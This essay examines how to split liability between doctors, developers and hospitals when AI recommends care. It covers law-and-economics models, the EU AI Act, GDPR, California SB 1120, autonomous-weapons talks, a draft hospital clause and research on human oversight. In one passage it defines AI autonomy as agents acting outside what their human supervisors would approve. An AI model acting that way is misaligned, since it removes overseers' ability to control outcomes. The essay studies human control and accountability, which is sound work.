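Golding proves that if the legal standard of care is set at the efficient level, both parties will meet it, however the rule splits the damages when both are careless. In the example with €2,000 of expected harm, suppose the developer has fixed the data. A doctor who skips the charts must pay for all of the remaining €1,000 of harm, so it makes sense to spend €300 on checking them. Similarly, if the doctor checks the charts, the developer avoids paying €1,000 by spending €750 to fix the data.

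They cannot both find it worthwhile to be careless either. For that to happen, the doctor would have to expect to pay less than €300 of the €2,000, and the developer less than €750. That would leave at least €950 that someone must pay, so one of them would do better to take care.

A minimum share for negligent operators matters only when both parties are careless. If the courts set the right standard and observe conduct accurately, that never happens, so the size of the minimum does not affect how careful people are, and 5% would work as well as 50%.

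Courts do make mistakes about conduct, and the size of the minimum can then matter. Golding considers errors that nobody can predict, such as a court misjudging how thoroughly the doctor read a chart. If these errors are not too large, each way of splitting the damages usually has a standard of care that works, but the right standard may differ between splits. If the parties know more about their own care than the court does, some splits work better than others. A legislature that fixed the doctor's share in advance would limit a court's ability to choose a better split.

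The ordinary negligence rule also leaves the family without compensation when everyone was careful. Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer pay in that case, whether or not the product was defective. In version B, the developer would pay €1 million and the doctor would pay nothing. This would give the developer a strong incentive to improve the system, and an unconditional floor would weaken that incentive.

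But their rule is harsh on careless operators. In version A, a negligent doctor would owe the entire €1 million if the family was not negligent, even though the system's recommendation was wrong. Guerra and colleagues show that the manufacturer still has the right incentives if operators are normally careful. If many doctors leave charts unread despite the threat of liability, the manufacturer avoids paying for those deaths and has less reason to prevent them.

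The right minimum also depends on whether one precaution makes another unnecessary. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care* (Guttel, Procaccia and Winter) describes two factories that pollute a lake and together cause €10 of harm. Each can buy a filter for €6. If one filter is enough to prevent the harm, one factory should buy it, but a factory that expects to pay only half of the damages would rather pay €5 than €6. Making one factory liable for a larger share of the damages would solve this.

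If both filters are needed, they cost €12 together, which is more than the €10 of harm they would prevent. But if one factory buys a filter, the other becomes the only polluter and is liable for the full €10, so it buys one too. Guttel and colleagues show that this kind of excessive care can occur under any rule for dividing damages, because a party that takes the precaution escapes liability. Changing the size of the minimum would therefore not prevent it. They propose a defence for parties who can show that their precaution became worthwhile only because others took too much care.

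They also suggest that negligent parties should share the damages or, if nobody was negligent, that everyone who caused the harm should. In version B, this could make the doctor pay despite being careful. Holding careful parties liable may be acceptable for factories, which profit from the activity and can insure against the cost, but it is harder to justify for an employee.

### Fixed shares of a total loss

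In some situations, a small fixed share is enough to make people choose well. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies a supply chain in which a disruption forces a company to cancel one of its contracts. The company that loses that contract then has to cancel one of its own, and so on. Companies can often choose which contract to cancel, and the goal is to find the cheapest chain of cancellations.

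Their fixed-weight rules give every company a set percentage of the total loss, whichever contracts the companies cancel. Applying them requires knowing only the network, which determines the percentages, and the total loss. Nobody has to establish what each company lost or what would have happened if it had chosen differently. This would be a great advantage after an accident, because the hospital cannot easily prove what would otherwise have happened to a patient who died on the ward.

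The rules work because companies in the model care only about how much they must pay. A company that owes 1% of the total loss pays least when the total is smallest, so even a tiny share gives it a reason to choose the option that minimizes the total, and it gives up nothing by doing so. The doctor, however, has to put effort into checking charts, and a 1% share might not be enough to justify that effort. Fixed-weight rules are therefore consistent with Holmstrom's result.

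Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that only fixed-weight rules meet four conditions: the companies choose the cheapest chain, payments depend only on losses that occurred, no two companies can gain by colluding, and doubling all the losses doubles the payments. Every company with a choice must have a positive share, even when its choice was irrelevant. Suppose a supplier can cancel a direct contract with a customer or one that runs through a distributor. Under the weights Gudmundsson and colleagues recommend, the supplier pays 75% of any loss and the distributor 25%, even if the supplier cancelled the direct contract and the distributor had no part in it.

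This is an unconditional floor, and it lacks the null-player property. Companies that sign such a contract in advance might accept that as a form of insurance. In simulations with 90 companies, 74 paid less on average under the fixed weights than when each paid for the direct loss it caused. The doctor in version B has not agreed to such a contract, and would get little in return for paying part of a loss that care could not have prevented.

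### When the shares cannot add up to one

Another limit on a floor comes from what people can foresee. The proof by Tibebu and Shemtaga that some responsibility can go unassigned when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop rests on four axioms:

1. Attributability: a participant can have a share only if they had a causal effect on the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
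3. Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share must reach a fixed threshold.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The result depends on how autonomous the AI agents are, which Tibebu and Shemtaga measure by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how much of the agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from the supervisor's. L is the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop, and |C| is the number of participants in the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents.

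The proof considers an outcome that only the participants in this loop can affect, so attributability gives everyone else a share of 0. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − L. The foreseeability bound then limits their combined share to |C| × (1 − L). Completeness requires this to be at least 1, which is impossible if

L > 1 − 1/|C|

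The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The proof does not use non-vacuity.

In one worked example, a doctor and two AI agents form a loop in a hospital. The lowest autonomy score is 0.175, below the threshold of 0.67, so the ceilings on their responsibility add up to as much as 2.475, well above the 1 needed to assign all of it. In a financial trading example, the score is 0.621 and the combined ceiling is 1.137. If the agents became more autonomous and the score rose to 0.7, the combined ceiling would fall to 0.9, leaving 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

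By the same reasoning, the shares of n people can add up to at most n × (1 − L). With one doctor, a 20% minimum is therefore impossible once L exceeds 0.8. For example, if one doctor works with nine AI agents and L is 0.85, the doctor's share can be at most 15%, even though the limits still allow all ten shares to add up to 1.

The theorem would not apply to the intensive-care case as described, because the system recommends and the doctor then decides. There would be a loop only if the system adjusted to the doctor's response before the decision was final. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that without such loops, full allocation is possible at any level of autonomy.

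### A rare accident without a machine

This last claim is false under their own axioms. Suppose a driver glances at a phone and kills a cyclist, and such a glance had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. If nobody else contributed, completeness requires the driver's share to be 1, but the foreseeability bound limits it to 0.0001, so full allocation is impossible even with one human and no machine or loop.

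Tibebu and Shemtaga describe the bound as absolute, so low foresight limits a person's share even if nobody else had better foresight. To show that full allocation is possible below their threshold, they assume that the participants' ceilings add up to at least 1. They defend this assumption with the legal test of whether an act was a necessary part of a sufficient set of causes. But an act can be a cause under that test even if nobody could have foreseen the result, as the driver's case shows.

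Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument from autonomy to limited foresight also has a gap, because a person with no information about a particular case can still expect a common outcome. They reason that autonomous agents leave the others with little information about the outcome, so nobody can give it a high probability. But if 95% of similar trades lose money, a trader can give a loss a probability of 95% without knowing anything about what the AI agents will do. The ceilings are low for rare outcomes, but they would be low without autonomous agents too.

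The ceilings also depend on how an investigator describes the outcome. The doctor in version B might have given this patient a 2% chance of dying on the ward, while the probability that at least one of the year's ward patients would die might have been close to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga group outcomes into types before applying the bound, so a broader type could raise the doctor's ceiling from 0.02 to almost 1 without any change in what the doctor knew or did.

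Tibebu and Shemtaga do not test any of this in their simulations. They generated 3,000 random groups of people and AI agents, and found unassigned responsibility only when the autonomy score L was above the threshold, 1 − 1/|C|. This result was guaranteed, because they calculated the unassigned part as 1 − |C| × (1 − L), which is positive exactly when L is above that threshold. They acknowledge that the simulations check whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

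The theorem therefore shows that a strict foreseeability limit can conflict with a fixed total, but it is a poor reason to conclude that autonomous AI makes a human minimum impossible. A lawmaker could instead divide damages in proportion to how well each party could foresee the harm. Those shares always add up to 1, and under this rule the driver would bear all the responsibility for the cyclist's death.

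### The cost of too high a floor

Requiring people to do a minimum share of the work can also make decisions worse. In Douer and Meyer's model, once the machine is more than about twice as sensitive as the operator, a 20% minimum contribution would require the operator to reject advice that is usually better than their own judgement.

Organisations may also treat the minimum as a target. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation that divides a task between people and AI agents as cheaply as possible, counting the cost of errors and other risks. If every available person costs more than some AI agent, the cheapest plan gives people exactly the minimum the rules require. Suppose a decision costs €20 when a person makes it and €5 when an AI agent does. With a 20% minimum, the average cost per decision is €8, and each further percentage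 point assigned to people adds 15 cents. If a lawmaker chose 20% as a safe minimum, expecting most organisations to assign more to people, most would probably not do so.

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women illustrates how too high a minimum could harm patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports the full results. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. At those rates, the AI-supported method would find about 67 more cases at screening for every 1,000 women with cancer. False alarms were no more common with AI.

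The radiologists also did 44% less reading, according to interim results that the medical news service ecancer described in January 2026. If the standard method takes two readings per mammogram, that leaves an average of about 1.1. A law that required two radiologists to read every mammogram would have prohibited the method that found more cancers. A minimum of one reading per mammogram would have fitted within the reduced workload.

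The evidence that patients benefited is weaker than the evidence on detection. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also kept radiologists involved, so it does not show what would happen if AI read mammograms alone. It supports lowering the minimum from two human readings to one, but a health service would need another trial before going from one to none.

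## Writing the minimum into law

A law that guarantees the operator a minimum role has to specify which decisions it covers, what the operator must do, and what happens if that role turns out to be a formality.

### Which decisions count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk AI systems mainly through lists. Annex III names high-risk uses, including ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who receives public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Annex I lists product safety laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product.

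The system in the intensive-care case would probably be high-risk under Annex I, because EU law usually treats software that guides treatment as a medical device and requires an outside body to assess it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only assist users or make a service more efficient. This change would not help the system's developer, because the software is itself the medical device. However, the regulation also allows the European Commission to limit specific duties for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

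With a list of high-risk uses, developers can know in advance whether a rule applies to them, but the list can omit dangerous uses. A developer can also conclude that a system covered by Annex III of the EU AI Act is not high-risk because, for instance, it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions. The developer must document this assessment and cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

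Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead applies in any sector if a decision has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Leaving a deteriorating patient on the ward would clearly have such an effect. But the article covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it stops applying once a person plays a real part. A responsibility floor cannot have this limit, because the hospital would escape the rest of the rule as soon as it added a doctor.

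Neither law was written for weapons, and the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes. International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems agreed on a description of these systems that covers any combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. Because the description depends on what a system can do, an army could not avoid it merely by having a soldier approve each strike.

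In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari warns that the description may be too broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The agreed wording requires only that they operate together. If different sensors and computers in a network find, check and attack each target, it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. A rule that reserves a role for the operator would then be hard to apply, because it would be unclear who the operator was.

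### Four ways to state the minimum

Once a rule applies, it can reserve the decision for a qualified person, require a certain number of people to check it, demand that human involvement be meaningful, or make a particular person answer for it. Enforcement varies a great deal:

| Minimum | Example | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified person decides | California's SB 1120 | State regulators of health plans and insurers | Financial penalties; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |
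| Two people check | EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | National market surveillance authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Involvement is meaningful | GDPR, Article 22 | National data protection authorities | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Involvement is meaningful | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The UK data protection regulator | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
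| A particular person answers | UK senior managers regime | Financial regulators | Unlimited fines and bans from the industry |
| A particular person answers | Command responsibility for war crimes | National courts and the International Criminal Court | Prison, up to a life sentence |
| Clear allocation of responsibility | Singapore's framework for AI agents | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |

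### Reserving the decision for a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

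The simplest way for an insurer to comply in name only is to have a doctor sign the software's proposed refusals in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. Reviews that short would violate SB 1120, since nobody can consider a clinical history in a second, but a regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove the violation.

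Arizona tries to prevent this more directly. Since July 2026, the state has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It is still difficult to prove that a doctor who agreed with the software did not think independently.

A similar law for the hospital would require a doctor to make any decision to keep a patient on the ward, which is the equivalent of refusing care. The doctor in version A would meet this requirement but breach the duty to consider the patient's history. The doctor in version B would meet both requirements. Such a law fits the difference in fault between the two cases much better than a fixed percentage does.

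### Requiring two people to check

Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone.

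The two-person check has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, and their mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests.

Where the rule does apply, the easiest way to comply in name only is to let the second person copy the first. Suppose each checker misses 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false matches will get past both. If the second checker always agrees with the first, 20% will get through, the same as with one person working alone.

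*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) classifies organisations by who has independent authority to accept the remaining risk of a software change, not by the number of approvals, because a company can require several approvals and still let one person overrule everyone else.

What the two people have to agree on also matters. Under Article 14(5), either can stop the deployer from acting on a false match. A two-person rule for the hospital should likewise require both doctors to approve a stay on the ward, so that an objection from either would reopen the decision.

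For other high-risk systems, the AI Act does not specify how many people must be involved or require them to review every case. Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could appoint a trained overseer but give them too many patients to follow, which would be compliance in name only.

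None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but the July 2026 regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that developers need, the one on quality management.

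If the intensive-care system is a medical device under Annex I, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to it before August 2028. Even then, systems already on the market will be largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. Each EU country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital might face no fine. The amended Act has also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Deployers must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

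### Requiring meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A solely automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

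An organisation could try to avoid these limits by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2017. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder case in December 2023. A bank had refused a person's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for them. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was low.

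The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. The bank that made the final decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it claimed not to have made a decision. The same could happen if a hospital blamed the software and its developer blamed the doctor.

The ruling does not define how much reliance on an automated system is too much. The doctor in the intensive-care case confirms 95% of the system's recommendations, which could mean that the doctor relies on the system or that the system is usually right. To tell which, a regulator would have to look at what the doctor read and how long each decision took. If the doctor's role was only nominal, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law to use the system.

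The United Kingdom has a similar test in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

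Failing the UK test has milder consequences than it would in the EU. For most data, an organisation may make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to health data, so the test protects patients more than loan applicants.

A quality test is harder to evade than a head count, but failure is also harder to prove. If a hospital required doctors to write a reason for each decision, they could paste in the same sentence every time without opening a patient's chart, and the file would still contain a reason for each decision.

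The EU's test may also change. The July 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR, but a separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A national rule that only refers to Article 22 could therefore become weaker without being amended, so writing the duty out in full is safer.

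### Making a particular person answer

British banks have had to assign responsibilities to particular senior managers since 2016, and regulators later extended this requirement to most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager for failing to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

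Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. It dropped that plan in 2016, so the regulator now has to prove that they had not. A named manager is therefore not automatically guilty when something goes wrong, which avoids the main objection to an unconditional floor.

Regulators have already applied the regime to an executive in charge of technology. In 2018, TSB Bank moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed an important supplier properly. His fine was about 0.2% of the bank's, so regulators held him personally responsible without making him pay a large share of the total.

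A firm could comply only on paper by naming a manager who has no real power over the system. A manager with real power could also collect reports and meeting notes to appear diligent without changing anything. The regime works best if the statement of responsibilities matches the manager's budget and authority.

Military law holds commanders responsible in a similar way. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule fits autonomous weapons poorly, because a machine cannot commit a crime. If a weapon kills civilians by error, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The commander could still be responsible for deciding to use a weapon they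 knew was unreliable.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It asks organisations to allocate responsibilities clearly among the people who develop, deploy and use an agent. It also asks them to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and to check that these approvals still work. The framework deals with roles and teams more than with named individuals. An organisation could nominally comply by drawing up a chart of responsibilities that nobody consults.

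### Human responsibility for weapons

In 2019, the parties to the UN weapons convention endorsed 11 guiding principles. One of them is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle has a similar aim to a responsibility floor, but it is not binding and does not specify how much responsibility humans must retain or which people must hold it.

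The US Department of Defense has a more detailed policy, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The department oversees its own compliance with the directive and can change it without asking Congress.

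The word "appropriate" allows an operator to do very little. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, so an army could argue that the commander exercised enough judgement by choosing the area and the type of target an hour before the attack. That may be reasonable for a system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea. It is much less reasonable in a city, where a bus that was carrying soldiers could be carrying civilians an hour later.

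The GGE on LAWS's provisional *Rolling text* (2025) addresses this problem by limiting what the weapon may do. Under the draft, states should restrict what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time. These are minimum conditions for control, and an inspector could check some of them against the weapon's settings.

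The draft uses "should" for the measures on human control but says governments "must ensure individual accountability", including through a responsible chain of human command. If an instrument kept this wording, an army would have a firm duty to hold someone accountable but a weaker duty to give that person control, which could produce moral crumple zones.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. A few weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had examined the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC supported the draft's requirement for human judgement and control and its four measures. But it criticised the absence of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the removal of a rule that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such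 as tanks and warships. These restrictions would leave less for human judgement to do, because a tank remains a military target, while a bus may stop being one.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not turn the report into a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. It also reports that the convention's consensus rule let opponents block a negotiating mandate, even though campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The experts will instead work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

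The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The new task keeps the agreed text under consideration, but any party can still block the result. So for now, the human role in autonomous weapons depends on the existing laws of war and each country's own policy.

### A clause for the intensive-care case

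A clause for the hospital could combine parts of these laws. The time limits in this draft are examples.

1. This rule applies whenever software recommends whether a ward patient should move to intensive care. Leaving the patient on the ward counts as a decision, even if nobody acts.
2. Only a doctor qualified to assess deteriorating patients may decide to keep the patient on the ward. Before deciding, the doctor must read the patient's chart and consider the patient's individual condition.
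3. If the software recommends a transfer, staff may begin it before a doctor has reviewed the recommendation. If no doctor has reviewed a ward recommendation within 30 minutes, the hospital must call a second doctor.
4. The hospital must give the doctor access to the chart, the authority to reverse any recommendation and enough time to review it. It may not assign a doctor more than ten recommendations an hour or set a target for how often doctors agree or disagree with the software.
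5. If the patient or family asks, the doctor must explain the decision, and the hospital must explain how it chose, tested and staffed the system. An explanation is not an admission of fault.
6. The hospital must name a senior manager who has the power to suspend the system. The manager breaches this rule if the hospital breaches paragraph 4 and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.
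7. This rule does not assign the doctor a percentage of responsibility. The hospital may recover compensation from the doctor only if it proves that the doctor breached paragraph 2 and had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm.
8. The health inspectorate may fine the hospital for a breach or suspend its use of the system, whether or not the breach harmed a patient.

Paragraph 1 names a specific use, as Annex III does, so the hospital knows the rule applies. It covers software that only makes recommendations, because a rule limited to solely automated decisions might stop applying once a doctor became involved. It also treats inaction as a decision, so it covers patients who stay where they are.

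Paragraph 2 follows California: it reserves the more dangerous decision for a clinician and specifies what the clinician must consider. "Read the patient's chart" is narrower than "exercise meaningful judgement", but an inspector can check whether the doctor opened the chart. The paragraph does not require a second doctor for every patient, because that would double the work and the second doctor might only copy the first.

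Paragraph 3 treats the two kinds of recommendation differently because a delay is more dangerous for a patient who needs intensive care. However, the doctor reverses 15 of the 300 transfer recommendations, so staff might start moving up to 15 patients per 1,000 who did not need to go. If intensive care is often full, the hospital may prefer to require approval for transfers too. The 30-minute limit is there because a patient on the ward stays there while waiting for the doctor, so requiring approval does not by itself protect them.

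A hospital could easily claim to have provided "enough time", and the claim would be hard to disprove, so paragraph 4 adds a number. At ten recommendations an hour, the doctor has six minutes for each, and reviewing 1,000 takes 100 hours. At 30 an hour, reviewing them takes about 33 hours, but the doctor has only two minutes for each. The hospital should time some careful reviews before choosing a figure. The ban on targets stops managers from discouraging reversals and doctors from reversing good recommendations to look independent.

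The duty to explain in paragraph 5 does not depend on fault, but some legal systems may need a separate provision to stop lawyers from using the doctor's explanation as evidence of negligence. The duty also fills a gap in EU law, because the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on Annex III systems, but not of those that rely on a medical device covered only by Annex I.

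Paragraph 6 borrows from the senior managers regime, including its requirement to prove that the manager failed. The doctor cannot reduce the number of patients on a shift or suspend the software for the whole hospital, so someone with those powers should answer for how the hospital uses them.

Under paragraph 7, the hospital could not recover any money from the doctor in version B, who read the chart and had no reason to reverse the recommendation. In version A, it could recover money from the doctor only if the doctor had time to read the chart. A minimum percentage for negligent doctors would add little, because they can already be sued and lose their licences. Paragraph 7 leaves the family's claims to the ordinary law.

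Paragraph 8 allows the inspectorate to act before anyone dies. The fine falls on the hospital because the hospital controls the staffing. The inspectorate can also suspend the system, because a public hospital may be exempt from fines or pay them out of money meant for patients. An EU country would probably have to present the clause as a rule about how hospitals organise care, since the AI Act limits how far national governments can restrict AI systems themselves. A hospital could adopt paragraphs 1 to 6 as internal policy without waiting for a law.

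## Giving the operator real control and checking it

Hospitals can promise doctors authority, information and time in a policy without providing them in practice. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) proposes asking whether the person "could competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome". To pass this test, the doctor in the intensive-care case needs the authority to refuse a recommendation, information that does not depend on the machine, enough time, the necessary skill, and protection from punishment for refusing. It is unfair to reserve a share of responsibility for a doctor who lacks any of these. The hospital's own records can often show what is missing.

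### What the operator needs

Authority to refuse means a reversal takes effect. Suppose the doctor reverses 35 recommendations to send patients to a ward, but the bed records show that only 20 of those patients went to intensive care. If there were enough free beds, someone must have overruled the doctor. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn of "authority confusion", where a system's design leaves it unclear whether the person or the machine decides. In a hospital, one sign of this would be two staff members each recording that the other made the decision.

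A doctor who sees only the system's summary can check whether the recommendation follows from it, but not whether it describes the patient accurately. The hospital could use the access log to find charts that the doctor never opened, or opened only after deciding. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first. If the hospital records that assessment before displaying the recommendation, it can also measure how often the doctor switches to the system's view. A doctor who does so in nine out of ten disagreements adds little independent judgement.

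Signs that the doctor lacks time include more cases than fit in a shift, approvals a few seconds apart, and rarer reversals as the queue grows. A lack of skill is harder to detect, because a certificate shows only that the doctor attended a course. Better evidence comes from cases where the doctor approved an error that colleagues caught using the same charts.

Punishment for overruling the system is rarely recorded as such. An inspector could look for forms that require written reasons for reversals but not for confirmations, appraisals that count reversals as mistakes, or worse shifts for doctors who often disagree with the system. Doctors should be protected even when a reversal turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds. Otherwise they will overrule the system only when they are certain, which is too late for many patients.

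### Monitoring, final approval and continued involvement

The operator's control also depends on when the machine asks for their input. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* analyses this with the help of oracle machines, an idea from the mathematical theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and the option of stopping the machine altogether does not count. This gives three arrangements:

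- **Monitoring:** The machine asks no real queries. The person can let it finish or stop it.
- **A single final approval:** The machine asks one real query at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result.
- **Continued involvement:** The machine asks several real queries, possibly without a fixed limit, and does more work after each answer.

A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject allows only monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver makes the final decision. With continued involvement, the driver might say they want to visit a sibling, and the planner would ask when, what they need to bring and who else is coming, and might then suggest the train.

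The doctor in the intensive-care case gives a single final approval, because whatever the doctor chooses becomes the decision. The system could instead involve the doctor earlier by asking them to confirm the patient's latest readings before it calculates the risk. In version B, that question might have exposed the error in the data.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* favours continued human involvement. A machine that can ask a person questions repeatedly can solve more problems than one that can ask the same person only once, and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But the paper also notes that the more often person and machine exchange information, the harder it is to trace an error to one of them. Its argument also concerns what is possible in principle, so it does not show that a tired doctor who answers ten questions per patient will catch more errors than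 one who makes a single decision.

The paper sorts the ways these arrangements fail into five categories:

| Where the failure lies | Examples |
|---|---|
| The machine | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs, changes in the machine's behaviour as it adapts |
| The process and workflow | Too little power or time to react, late warnings, unrealistic expectations, lack of support |
| The interface between human and machine | Incomprehensible or incomplete outputs, poor design, too little training |
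| The human | Too much trust in the machine, fatigue, stress, lack of courage, conflicting intentions |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or social expectations, unsuitable workplace requirements |

The list came from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, in which developers often dismissed anything outside their software as human error. It can be used as a checklist, but it does not show how common each failure is. The paper suggests that monitoring is especially prone to human failures such as fatigue, and that a single final approval depends heavily on a clear interface.

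The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe combined several of these failures. The safety driver's job was to monitor the car with hands hovering over the wheel, and the car had required no action from the driver for 19 minutes. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collion but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down since before the system detected the pedestrian. An attentive driver might have seen her without a warning, but Uber had designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse.

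### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies required. Newer experiments test this by planting known errors in a machine's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

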